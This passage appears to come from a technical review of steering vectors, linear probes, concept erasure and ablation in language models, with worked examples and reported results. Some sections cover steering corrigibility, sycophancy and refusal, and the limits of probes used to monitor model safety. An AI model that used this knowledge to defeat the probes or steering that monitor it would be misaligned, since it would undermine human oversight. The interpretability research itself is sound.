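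The numbers also don't show that the large vector opened a pathway like the one in the h1 example. If the effect were proportional to the vector's length, shrinking the vector 77-fold in Qwen would reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which matches the measured value. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, within the error range of the measured 0.017. Finding a threshold would require testing intermediate strengths.

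By contrast, Shih and colleagues created a case in which an edit changes something the model then uses in its computation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the token where the model had just written this bit, flipping the bit internally but leaving the visible text alone. On test items where the original and flipped bits led to different next states, the model's next state matched the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. The same kind of edit in random subspaces had this effect in about 2% of cases. When the team changed the upcoming move, the model's prediction changed to match, which a push towards one fixed answer would not explain.

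A function vector also worked in the 80% version, producing the intended next state in 64% of cases, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. Two edits with similar success rates therefore changed the activation in largely different ways.

### Controls for a positive result

**Random directions of equal length** test whether any push of that size would have the same effect. They are easy to beat because, by Shafran and Geva's estimate, sensitivity concentrates in about 1% of the dimensions, and a random direction has only about 1% of its squared length there. A direction for a different concept is a harder comparison. In Shih and colleagues' results for Qwen, the intended vector clearly beat the random one but did no better than a vector for another task, so its success is little evidence about the past tense in particular. In Llama, only the intended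 vector had a clearly positive effect. Even that result shows that the particular direction matters but doesn't show that the model uses it at the values that occur naturally.

**Dose–response curves** show how behaviour changes as α varies, including to negative values. A direction tied to a behaviour should raise it at one sign of α and lower it at the other, whereas general damage to the model would tend to have the same effect at both. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer matching each behaviour. For corrigibility, here a willingness to accept changes to itself, the figures were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 at multipliers of −1, 0 and +1. For sycophancy they were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the score. With 50 test questions, the small drop at +1 could be noise, but these figures are no evidence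 that adding the vector increases sycophancy in that model.

A smooth curve through the natural range is better evidence than one that stays flat there and shows an effect only far beyond it, provided the effect within the range is large enough to matter. The h1 example would produce the second kind of curve. Wu and colleagues found that larger factors always made responses less relevant to the user's instruction. In later layers the concept became more prominent as the factor grew, but in earlier layers it eventually faded again. One direction can therefore look better than another just because researchers used a larger factor, unless they compare the two at the same level of side effects.

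Testing a steered model on unrelated text directly checks whether the added vector damages the model. Turner and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text it reads. Their wedding vector multiplied GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 0.875 on sentences from wedding-related documents and by 0.994 on other sentences, so it improved prediction where weddings were relevant and barely changed it elsewhere. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for its effects at that strength, though an average over many sentences can hide harm to a few.

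Steering can be compared with prompting, which produces the behaviour through the model's ordinary computation. When Turner and colleagues put the word "weddings" before each sentence instead of adding a steering vector, perplexity fell to 0.890 times its original value on wedding-related sentences but rose to 1.132 times on the others. Adding the vector was evidently not equivalent to inserting the word. A single word is a crude prompt, so the result doesn't show that steering works better than a well-written instruction.

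*AxBench* makes a more demanding comparison, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. For each concept, they chose each steering method's best strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting scored 0.894 on average, difference-in-means vectors 0.239, SAE latents 0.165 and linear-probe directions 0.098. The best steering method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, scored 0.543.

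The result for SAEs is disputed. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the low score to poor automatic labels for the latents, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to their work, claims in its subtitle that "Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". Either way, the benchmark measures how well a method controls a model, not whether the model uses the direction.

For claims about mechanism, prompts are more useful as a source of measurements. Researchers can prompt for the behaviour, record how far the projection on v moves, and steer by that amount. If the prompt produces the behaviour but steering by the same amount doesn't, the movement along v isn't enough to explain it. Steering further than this can still be useful for control, but it no longer tests what happened under the prompt. The large pushes on entity latents that Che and Li re-examined have this problem.

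### Why a failure to steer shows little

A steering attempt can fail because the model doesn't depend on the concept at that point, or because the researchers chose the wrong settings. Turner and colleagues found that adding the activation for "Love" without subtracting "Hate" had no visible effect on the insulting completion, but adding the difference between the two worked. If they had tried only the first version, they might have concluded that GPT-2-XL had no direction of this kind. Liang and colleagues' failure to steer answers about technical drawings could also have either cause.

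Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, measured how much steering depends on the source of v. They kept the steering operation fixed and varied the texts and tokens from which they took the activations. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, writing in an emoji-heavy style, refusing, and giving readable but false answers. An output counted as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable.

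The best basic source of steering vectors that Ye and colleagues found was the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had answered. Vectors from this token succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, while vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that already displayed the behaviour, with no prompt, succeeded 19.8% of the time. The researchers argue that steering works best with activations from just before a model does something, rather than from text in which it has already done it.

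They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, where the model has largely finished the task once the answer appears. Activations from before the answer again gave much better vectors. They then took vectors made from prompts and answers together and removed the component along a direction obtained from pre-answer activations. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma-2-9B, and by 8 and 19 percentage points in the other two models. One exception was in Qwen, where averaging over a prompt and its answer worked slightly better than using the last token of the prompt alone (52.7% against 50.6%).

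Activations from just before an answer reflect the question and the wording that leads up to the answer, as well as the target behaviour. Ye and colleagues removed much of the effect of the question and wording by subtracting the activation on a matched prompt, which had the same final question and opening words but no request for the target behaviour or examples of it. With vectors built from averages, steering success in Gemma-2-9B was 86.3% with this method, 60.1% when they subtracted ordinary negative examples, and 28.8% when they subtracted nothing.

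These differences all arose with the same models, targets and steering operation, so a researcher who tried only a poor source could easily conclude that the model lacks the direction. Searching many settings makes that mistake less likely, but the best result will look good partly by luck. Ye and colleagues' main figures are the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths, and they acknowledge that the absolute numbers may be too high. When they chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others, the last token of the prompt was still a better source than the averaged answer.

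## Why the best detector is often not the best steering direction

Researchers often reuse a successful probe's direction for steering, although part of that direction doesn't help with steering. A good probe's weights pick up the concept and also cancel noise that would obscure it, and cancelling noise does not help move an activation towards the other class.

### The best linear detector

Let d be the difference in means before scaling to length 1. Activations also vary within each class because of topic, wording and other factors. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes this variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of h, and its other cells show how strongly pairs of entries rise and fall together.

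A probe with weights w gives an activation the score w·h. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·d, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. Detection works best when the gap is large compared with the spread, so the best w maximises

J(w) = (w·d)² / (wᵀΣw)

Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w rescales the space so that the noise is equally strong in every direction. The ratio becomes (u·Σ^(−1/2)d)² / |u|², which is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)d. Converting back gives

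w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

The Fisher discriminant is the direction Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. Unlike d, which doesn't account for noise, the discriminant gives less weight to noisy directions, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of d that lie along them.

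Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 2 higher on average when the concept is present, and the second has the same average either way, so d = (2, 0). Within each class, the entries have variances of 6 and 3 and a covariance of 4. Then Σ⁻¹d = (3, −4), or (0.6, −0.8) after scaling to length 1.

| Direction | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
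| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.45 | 0.72 |
| Fisher discriminant, (0.6, −0.8) | 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Second entry alone, (0, 1) | 0 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

The best detector gives the second entry the larger weight, even though that entry on its own contains no information about the concept. The noise raises and lowers both entries together, so the detector can use the second entry to estimate the noise in the first and subtract it.

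Which direction steers better depends on the layers that follow. If the output is L = h1, a push of length 1 along the difference in means raises L by 1, while a push of the same length along the discriminant raises it by only 0.6. If the later layers instead cancel noise as the discriminant does, with L = 0.6·h1 − 0.8·h2, the two effects swap and the discriminant steers better. So the algebra shows that the two directions differ, but not that the difference in means is better for steering.

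The difference in means, d, should still often steer better than the discriminant. When the concept changes, the activation moves by d on average, so adding d imitates the natural change, including its effect on L if L is roughly linear. In the example, adding the discriminant raises one entry and lowers the other, although the noise usually moves them together. A push of length 1 shifts the projection by two standard deviations along the discriminant, but by only 0.4 along the difference in means. Pushing along the discriminant therefore takes the activation out of its natural range much sooner.

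### Weights and activation patterns

Brain researchers faced this problem before today's language models existed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) observe in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a mental process originates. A classifier's weights can mislead the surgeon because they may be large at a site that carries only noise, which the classifier subtracts from the signals at other sites.

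Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In the "cat" and "happy" example, the second entry was a suppressor for "cat". *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that if we read the weights (1, −1) in such a case as measures of importance, we will conclude that both entries matter equally.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which is the covariance of each entry of the activation with the probe's score:

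a = Cov(h)·w

Here Cov(h) includes the variation between classes as well as within them. In the two-entry example, with equal numbers in each class, the class difference raises the variance of the first entry from 6 to 7. Multiplying the resulting matrix by (0.6, −0.8) gives (1, 0), so the pattern points along the difference in means. The same is true of any Fisher discriminant, because Cov(h) equals Σ plus a multiple of ddᵀ, and multiplying this by Σ⁻¹d gives a multiple of d.

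*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and calls the weights the "filter". It also classes an SAE's encoder as a filter and its decoder as a pattern.

Haufe and colleagues' correction removes entries that only help the probe cancel noise. The resulting activation pattern still measures only correlation, so the correction can't remove entries like h1 in the three-coordinate model, which vary with the concept but have no causal effect.

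### Moving from the detector to the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between the two ends. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. An activation in these models has several thousand entries, and with fewer examples than entries the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore added a constant λ to its diagonal:

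w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

When λ is small, the direction is strongly corrected for noise. As λ grows, it outweighs Σ, and the direction approaches the difference in means. Here λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-entry example τ is 4.5, and setting λ = τ gives (0.88, −0.47), which lies between the small-λ direction and the difference in means. The main experiment covered 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the difference in means.

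Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. To keep side effects equal, they then compared all the directions at strengths that caused the same small change.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability gap between a true answer and the most likely false one on TruthfulQA questions. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the opening of a Yelp review. The table shows which values of λ worked best at a layer just under halfway through each model. Its last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ, close to the best detector, as a fraction of the effect of steering with the difference in means.

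| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

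In every row, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detector was. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and the difference in means had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Gemma's difference in means was barely better than chance at detecting truthfulness, yet adding it moved the model towards true answers.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the explanation that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along the difference in means. Directions near the best detector had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as pushes along the difference in means. They used these cosines and lengths to predict how steering would vary with λ, and the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions of how strongly each direction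 would steer were less accurate. For sentiment in Qwen, the direction at λ = 100τ was predicted to steer 1.19 times as strongly as the difference in means but steered 1.51 times as strongly, so some of the push at right angles to the difference in means also affected the model.

They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions instead of fourteen. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were nearer the difference in means than the best directions for detection. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference in means did not steer at all. In four of the 59, the two ranges overlapped, but the range for steering extended further towards the difference in means. The 60 results are far from independent, since they come from the same three models and two datasets, but they make it unlikely that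 the pattern depends on a lucky choice of layer.

The exact point where steering peaks is much less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen on one set of reviews steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means on another set. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

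Matching the texts also changed how well the detector steered. For sentiment, it became much weaker, with 22–54% of the effect of the difference in means. For truthfulness in Gemma, it became stronger than the difference in means, mostly because the difference in means lost two thirds of its effect. The best steering direction there was still closer to the difference in means than the best detector was, but the size of the gap between them changed.

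Directions that cause equal change on neutral sentences may not cause equal disturbance on the questions and reviews. Sadeghi and Becker varied the permitted change over a sixteen-fold range, and the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond in all six cases. They derived their detectors from a formula instead of training them, so a probe fitted by logistic regression to a small dataset could behave differently.

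### Carrying directions between models

The distinction also affects how to transfer a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's. The map from model A to model B turns a change in A's activation into a change in B's, so it can convert a steering vector for A into one for B. Using A's probe on model B requires the reverse map, which estimates A's activation from B's so that the probe can score it.

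Across twelve cases (six ordered pairs of models, each tested on two concepts), probes carried over from the other model kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Differences in means carried over in the same way kept 44–93% of the target's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the cases. However, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

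Part of the probes' advantage comes from the AUROC scale, which has a ceiling. A probe near that ceiling can lose a third of its separation between classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes did better in nine cases instead of 11. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering. The results suggest that these models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but three models are too few to establish that.

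### Labels for the input and labels for the behaviour

A difference in means reflects whatever distinguishes the two labelled groups, and for steering, the choice of labels can matter more than the correction for noise. Sadeghi and Becker's third concept was whether a model could answer a factual question. They gave each model 4,000 questions, allowed "I don't know" as a reply, and subtracted the average activation on questions the model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from the average on questions it never answered correctly. Adding this difference raised the rate of "I don't know" on questions the model had been getting wrong inconsistently, by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in Llama. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

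The models already declined to answer most questions in the "no correct answer" group (68–92%, depending on the model). The labels therefore largely recorded whether a model declined to answer, which was the behaviour the researchers were steering towards.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones to Gemma 2 2B, labelling each question by whether its subject exists. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet adding the difference in means made the model refuse fewer questions about invented things and make up more answers. One SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but multiplying its value by up to 50 did not change the refusal rate.

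These two failures are good evidence that accurate detection does not guarantee control. The probe's score is weaker evidence of what the model has learned, because invented names look unusual. Classifying names by the length of their input embedding, before the model had computed anything, was correct in 83% of cases.

### A cosine of 0.12

Galeone and colleagues' main measurement is the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction. They made both from the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. Their detection direction is the average row for five cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus the average for five confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). The refusal direction contrasts four words typical of refusals with four typical of compliance. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Two random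 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

The overlap between the word lists could produce this number by itself. "I" is on the promoted side of both directions and "The" is on the opposing side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the rows for different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, each shared word would contribute 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05 to the dot product, positive for "I" and "The" and negative for "It", so the dot product would be 0.05. The squared lengths would be 2/5 and 1/2, so the cosine would be 0.05/√0.2 ≈ 0.11.

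Real token rows aren't exactly perpendicular, so the match could be partly a coincidence, but it still weakens the case for treating 0.12 as a fact about how models represent knowledge. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and argued that an artefact of word choice would not recur across different vocabularies. But they used the same lists for every model, so the same overlaps recurred too. They also found almost identical values before and after Gemma's instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200), but the calculation uses only the unembedding matrix, so this shows only that tuning hardly changed the relevant rows.

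They did compare the refusal direction with the difference in means, which does not depend on chosen words, and found a cosine similarity of −0.06. This supports their claim that the two directions are far apart, but it doesn't show that every good detector is far from the refusal direction.

In a contrasting case, one vector worked for both detection and steering. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma always wrapped it in code block marks. The vector was the unembedding row for an opening brace minus the row for the marks that open a code block. The activation's projection on this vector separated wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding the vector in late layers removed the wrapping from every answer. None of 100 random directions did so.

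This success is less surprising than it looks, because adding a token's row near the end of the network raises that token's logit almost directly. The JSON case also uses the same vector for detection and steering, so the cosine between the two directions is 1 by definition and shouldn't be compared with the cosine of 0.12. A difference in means computed from wrapped and unwrapped outputs was nearly perpendicular to that vector.

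Galeone and colleagues therefore reject the cosine between a detector and a steering direction as a way to predict whether steering will work. When they built the detector independently, the cosine was near chance for both JSON and invented entities, although only JSON had a direction that both detected and steered well. Two detectors of invented entities, each with an AUROC of about 1, had a cosine of just 0.11 with each other. If many different directions detect a concept, the cosine with a steering direction depends largely on which detector is chosen. They suggest testing instead whether the steering direction also detects the concept. The JSON direction had an AUROC near 1, compared with about 0.7 for the refusal direction.

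### Did control fail?

By that test, the hand-picked detection direction does better than the paper's title suggests. It separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. Adding it raised refusals from 60% to 85% on an easy set of 20 invented entities, and the model still answered all 20 questions about real entities correctly. Adding the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction raised refusals to 80%. That difference of one answer in 20 is too small to be meaningful, but these results don't show that the detection direction was worse.

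A larger test gave a similar result. On 100 invented entities, the pure detection direction reduced fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real entities. Since the direction promotes words like "Unfortunately", it could have this effect by making a cautious opening more likely, even if it plays no part in how the model recognises an unknown name.

Galeone and colleagues proposed fixing this by rotating the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On 60 new questions about invented subjects, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% without steering to 73% for obvious inventions, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. It caused one false refusal among 55 real questions. But they did not report results for the unrotated direction on the same questions, so we can't tell whether the rotation helped. The rotated direction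 still had a cosine of 0.97 with the detection direction, so its success is further evidence that a direction very close to a good detector can steer.

### Choosing where to steer by causal effect

The same problem arises when researchers use probes to choose which parts of a model to steer. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking attention heads. One ranks heads by the accuracy of a linear probe trained on each head's output, and the other by how much each head contributes to a change in the model's response.

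To make the causal ranking, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request to answer in prose or in verse, and recorded the model's response to each. They then ran the prose prompt again, replaced one head's output with its output from the verse prompt, and computed

effect = log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

Both probabilities are for the whole response, given the prose prompt and the replaced output. The heads to steer were those that most favoured the verse response. This method works for behaviours, such as writing in verse, that can't be identified from a single token.

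The experiments covered three models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters and three behaviours: writing verse, refusing, and giving less sycophantic criticism. A response counted as a success only if a language model gave it full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of attention heads, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by causal effect, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. A version that took less computation, estimating the causal effects from gradients, also reached 40%.

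The advantage of causal selection over probes depended on how the team steered. When they added a difference in means to the chosen heads, the average success rate was 51% for causal selection and 37% for probes. When they replaced each head's output with a scaled average, the rates were 39% and 37%. Probes beat both causal rankings in five of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and steering method. One of the five was verse in Qwen with replaced outputs, where the success rate was 45% for probes and 20% for causal selection.

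Some of the probes' disadvantage may come from reading each head's output only at the final token, rather than from their lack of causal evidence, since the causal score took the whole response into account. For some models and behaviours, steering every head at once also worked as well as steering carefully chosen heads.

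## Ablation: what removing a direction shows

Ablation removes a value the model computed, while steering adds one the researcher chose. Ablation therefore comes closer to testing whether the model's behaviour depends on a direction. But the result also depends on what replaces the removed value and on how later layers respond to the change.

### What replaces the missing value

An activation always has some value along a direction, so removing that value means replacing it with another. The simplest edit, h′ = h − (v·h)v, sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the value from a different input.

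Zero is often a strange replacement value because it can be far from the values the model normally computes. Suppose the value along v is 10 when a concept is present and 8 when it is absent. Setting it to zero puts it far below its normal range in both cases. Setting it to the mean, 9, removes the difference between the two cases and keeps it close to normal values. Resampling gives 8 or 10, which are both normal values, but sometimes leaves the value unchanged.

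Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three edits on one scale. They take two matched inputs that differ in the concept. If the input being edited has the value a, its partner has the value a′, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing a with a constant c gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − c) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the pair, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the example, zero ablation applies a dose of 2(9 − 0)/(8 − 10) = −9 to an input with the concept, which moves it nine times as far from the midpoint as a full swap. An input without the concept gets a dose of +9, which exaggerates the concept's absence. If performance drops, the cause could be the loss of the concept or an extreme value that never occurs naturally.

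Mean ablation therefore tests whether behaviour depends on how the value varies between inputs, and resampling tests whether it depends on having this input's value. Zero ablation tests something similar only when natural values are centred near zero. Ahmad and colleagues point out that even mean ablation affects some pairs more than others. If a pair's two values are close together and the overall mean is away from their midpoint, the change is large relative to the gap between them.

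### Erasing a concept

The edits above act on one chosen direction. To test whether a model needs the concept, researchers must remove every direction a probe could use to detect it. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), they train a linear probe, project out the directions it uses, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

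In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found a way to do it in one step. They proved that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used to fit probes. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, replacing each activation by its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. After that replacement, the predictor gets the same input every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

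For a concept with two classes, it is enough to remove the difference in means, d. Projecting out d would do, but LEACE makes a smaller edit. In the two-class case its formula reduces to

h′ = h − d · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·d)

where μ is the overall mean and w is the Fisher discriminant. The edit reads the concept with the best detector and subtracts along the difference in means, so it uses each direction for the job it does well.

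In the earlier two-entry example, d was (2, 0) and the discriminant was (3, −4). With μ = 0, projecting out d changes an activation (p, q) to (0, q), while LEACE changes it to (4q/3, q). LEACE replaces the first entry with its best linear prediction from the second, which keeps the noise the two entries share but removes the concept. With equal numbers in each class, the average squared size of the edit is 1.67 for LEACE and 7 for the projection.

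Two classes can still be distinguishable when their averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank them. Suppose one class always scores 0, and the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. A nonlinear classifier may also recover the concept, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear.

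### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties a model needs. They studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. After erasing a property from the final layer, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. For the results in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%.

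| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
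| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not hurt BERT's performance. This result applies only to the final layer, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier ones. The best evidence that BERT uses a property is for parts of speech, because erasing them hurt performance far more than removing random directions did.

The result for dependency labels, which describe how words relate grammatically, is much weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random ruined its predictions. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target word hidden, INLP's count reached 820 directions, more than the space contains. Accuracy was 4.67% after both the targeted and the random removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

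In a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether INLP had removed anything besides the property. They supplied the true labels as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels. Adding the labels and retraining improved even the unedited model by three to four points, which makes the recovery less reassuring.

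The errors are more persuasive evidence. With the target word hidden, erasing information about coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 72.9%. Accuracy on nouns fell less, from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". We would expect mistakes like these from a model that had lost information about parts of speech.

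The erasure method can change the conclusion about where a model uses a property. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT with both INLP and LEACE. INLP removed 360 directions without fully erasing the property, and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP's earlier peak may therefore reflect damage to other content. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) also found INLP imprecise. In two of its three cases, random projections hurt the model more than INLP did. This never happened with LEACE or with projecting out differences in means.

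### Silencing as a test for safety probes

In 2026 an independent researcher proposed a similar requirement for probes that monitor a model's safety. A probe's direction should detect a behaviour, steer it and "silence" it, meaning that the behaviour becomes rarer when the direction is projected out. According to the proposal, only silencing proves that the model depends on the direction. The researcher compared difference-in-means directions with directions from logistic-regression probes and reported that all of them could steer.

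| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference in means | Removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 percentage points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Not silenced (AUROC 0.49) | Not silenced at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The middle rows show that two directions that both detect and steer a behaviour can have different effects when removed. The proposed explanation is that a difference in means can consist largely of a confound, such as how formal the prompts are, so removing it leaves the part that affects the behaviour in place.

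The evidence has problems, though. According to the text, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but the table gives 0.49 for one of the Mistral directions. If 0.49 is right, that direction did no better than chance, and its failure to silence refusals is not evidence about good detectors. The text also refers to four model families, while the table covers three. A rule for predicting which directions will silence a behaviour classifies 22 cases correctly, but its threshold was chosen on those same cases.

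"Proves" is also too strong, because ablation can give a false positive, as it did in the three-coordinate model. It can also miss a dependence if the model has another copy of the information.

### Refitting the probe after ablation

In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang checks directly for copies of a concept that remain after ablation. Suppose a binary concept y appears twice in an activation, h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. The model's performance collapses if its output depends on the first entry, and stays the same if it depends on the second. Neither result shows how the model would behave without y, because y is still in the activation.

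Jiang concludes that the size of the drop in performance can't show whether the model needed the concept. A collapse still shows that the model was using the first entry, even though it could in principle have used the second. If performance doesn't change, the probe's direction doesn't matter on its own, but the model may still use y.

Jiang tested this on small networks that track a changing state, including transformers and alternatives such as Mamba. In Parity, the network outputs whether the input so far has an odd or even number of ones. In S₃, it tracks the order of three objects as they swap places, and in Dyck it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one probe's direction and fitted a new probe, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 runs. In one transformer on Dyck, both probes scored 1.000, so the depth was still perfectly readable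 after the removal, but the transformer's performance fell by close to a third.

The LEACE theorem explains why refitting works so often. Erasure requires equal class averages, and projecting out a probe's direction makes them equal only if that direction is parallel to the difference in means. In the two-entry example, projecting out the best detector leaves averages that differ by (1.28, 0.96), and a new probe has an AUROC of 0.65. If the difference in means is projected out instead, a new probe's AUROC is 0.5. Jiang's objection is therefore a serious problem for the probe column in the silencing table, but less serious for the other column if the class averages on the test inputs still differ along the same direction.

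Jiang then used INLP to remove whole subspaces and measured the relative loss, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the gap between original accuracy and chance. On Parity and S₃, the representations had looked irrelevant when Jiang removed one direction at a time, because the small networks lost between 0 and 4.9%. When Jiang removed the subspace, the networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 0.039 for random subspaces of the same size. Two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity lost 0.71 (Pythia-160M) and 0.89 (Mamba-130M), compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces.

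The large losses are less surprising in the small networks. For Parity and S₃, the state is also the answer, and Jiang usually erased it at the last of four layers. An output layer normally reads that last activation linearly, apart from a normalisation step, so if no linear probe can recover the answer there, the network will usually perform poorly too. The test would be more informative at a layer where the network still had computation left to do.

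In one exception, a Mamba network trained on Parity still solved the task after INLP removed 23 directions and reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514. A model may therefore retain a concept even when a linear probe can't find it.

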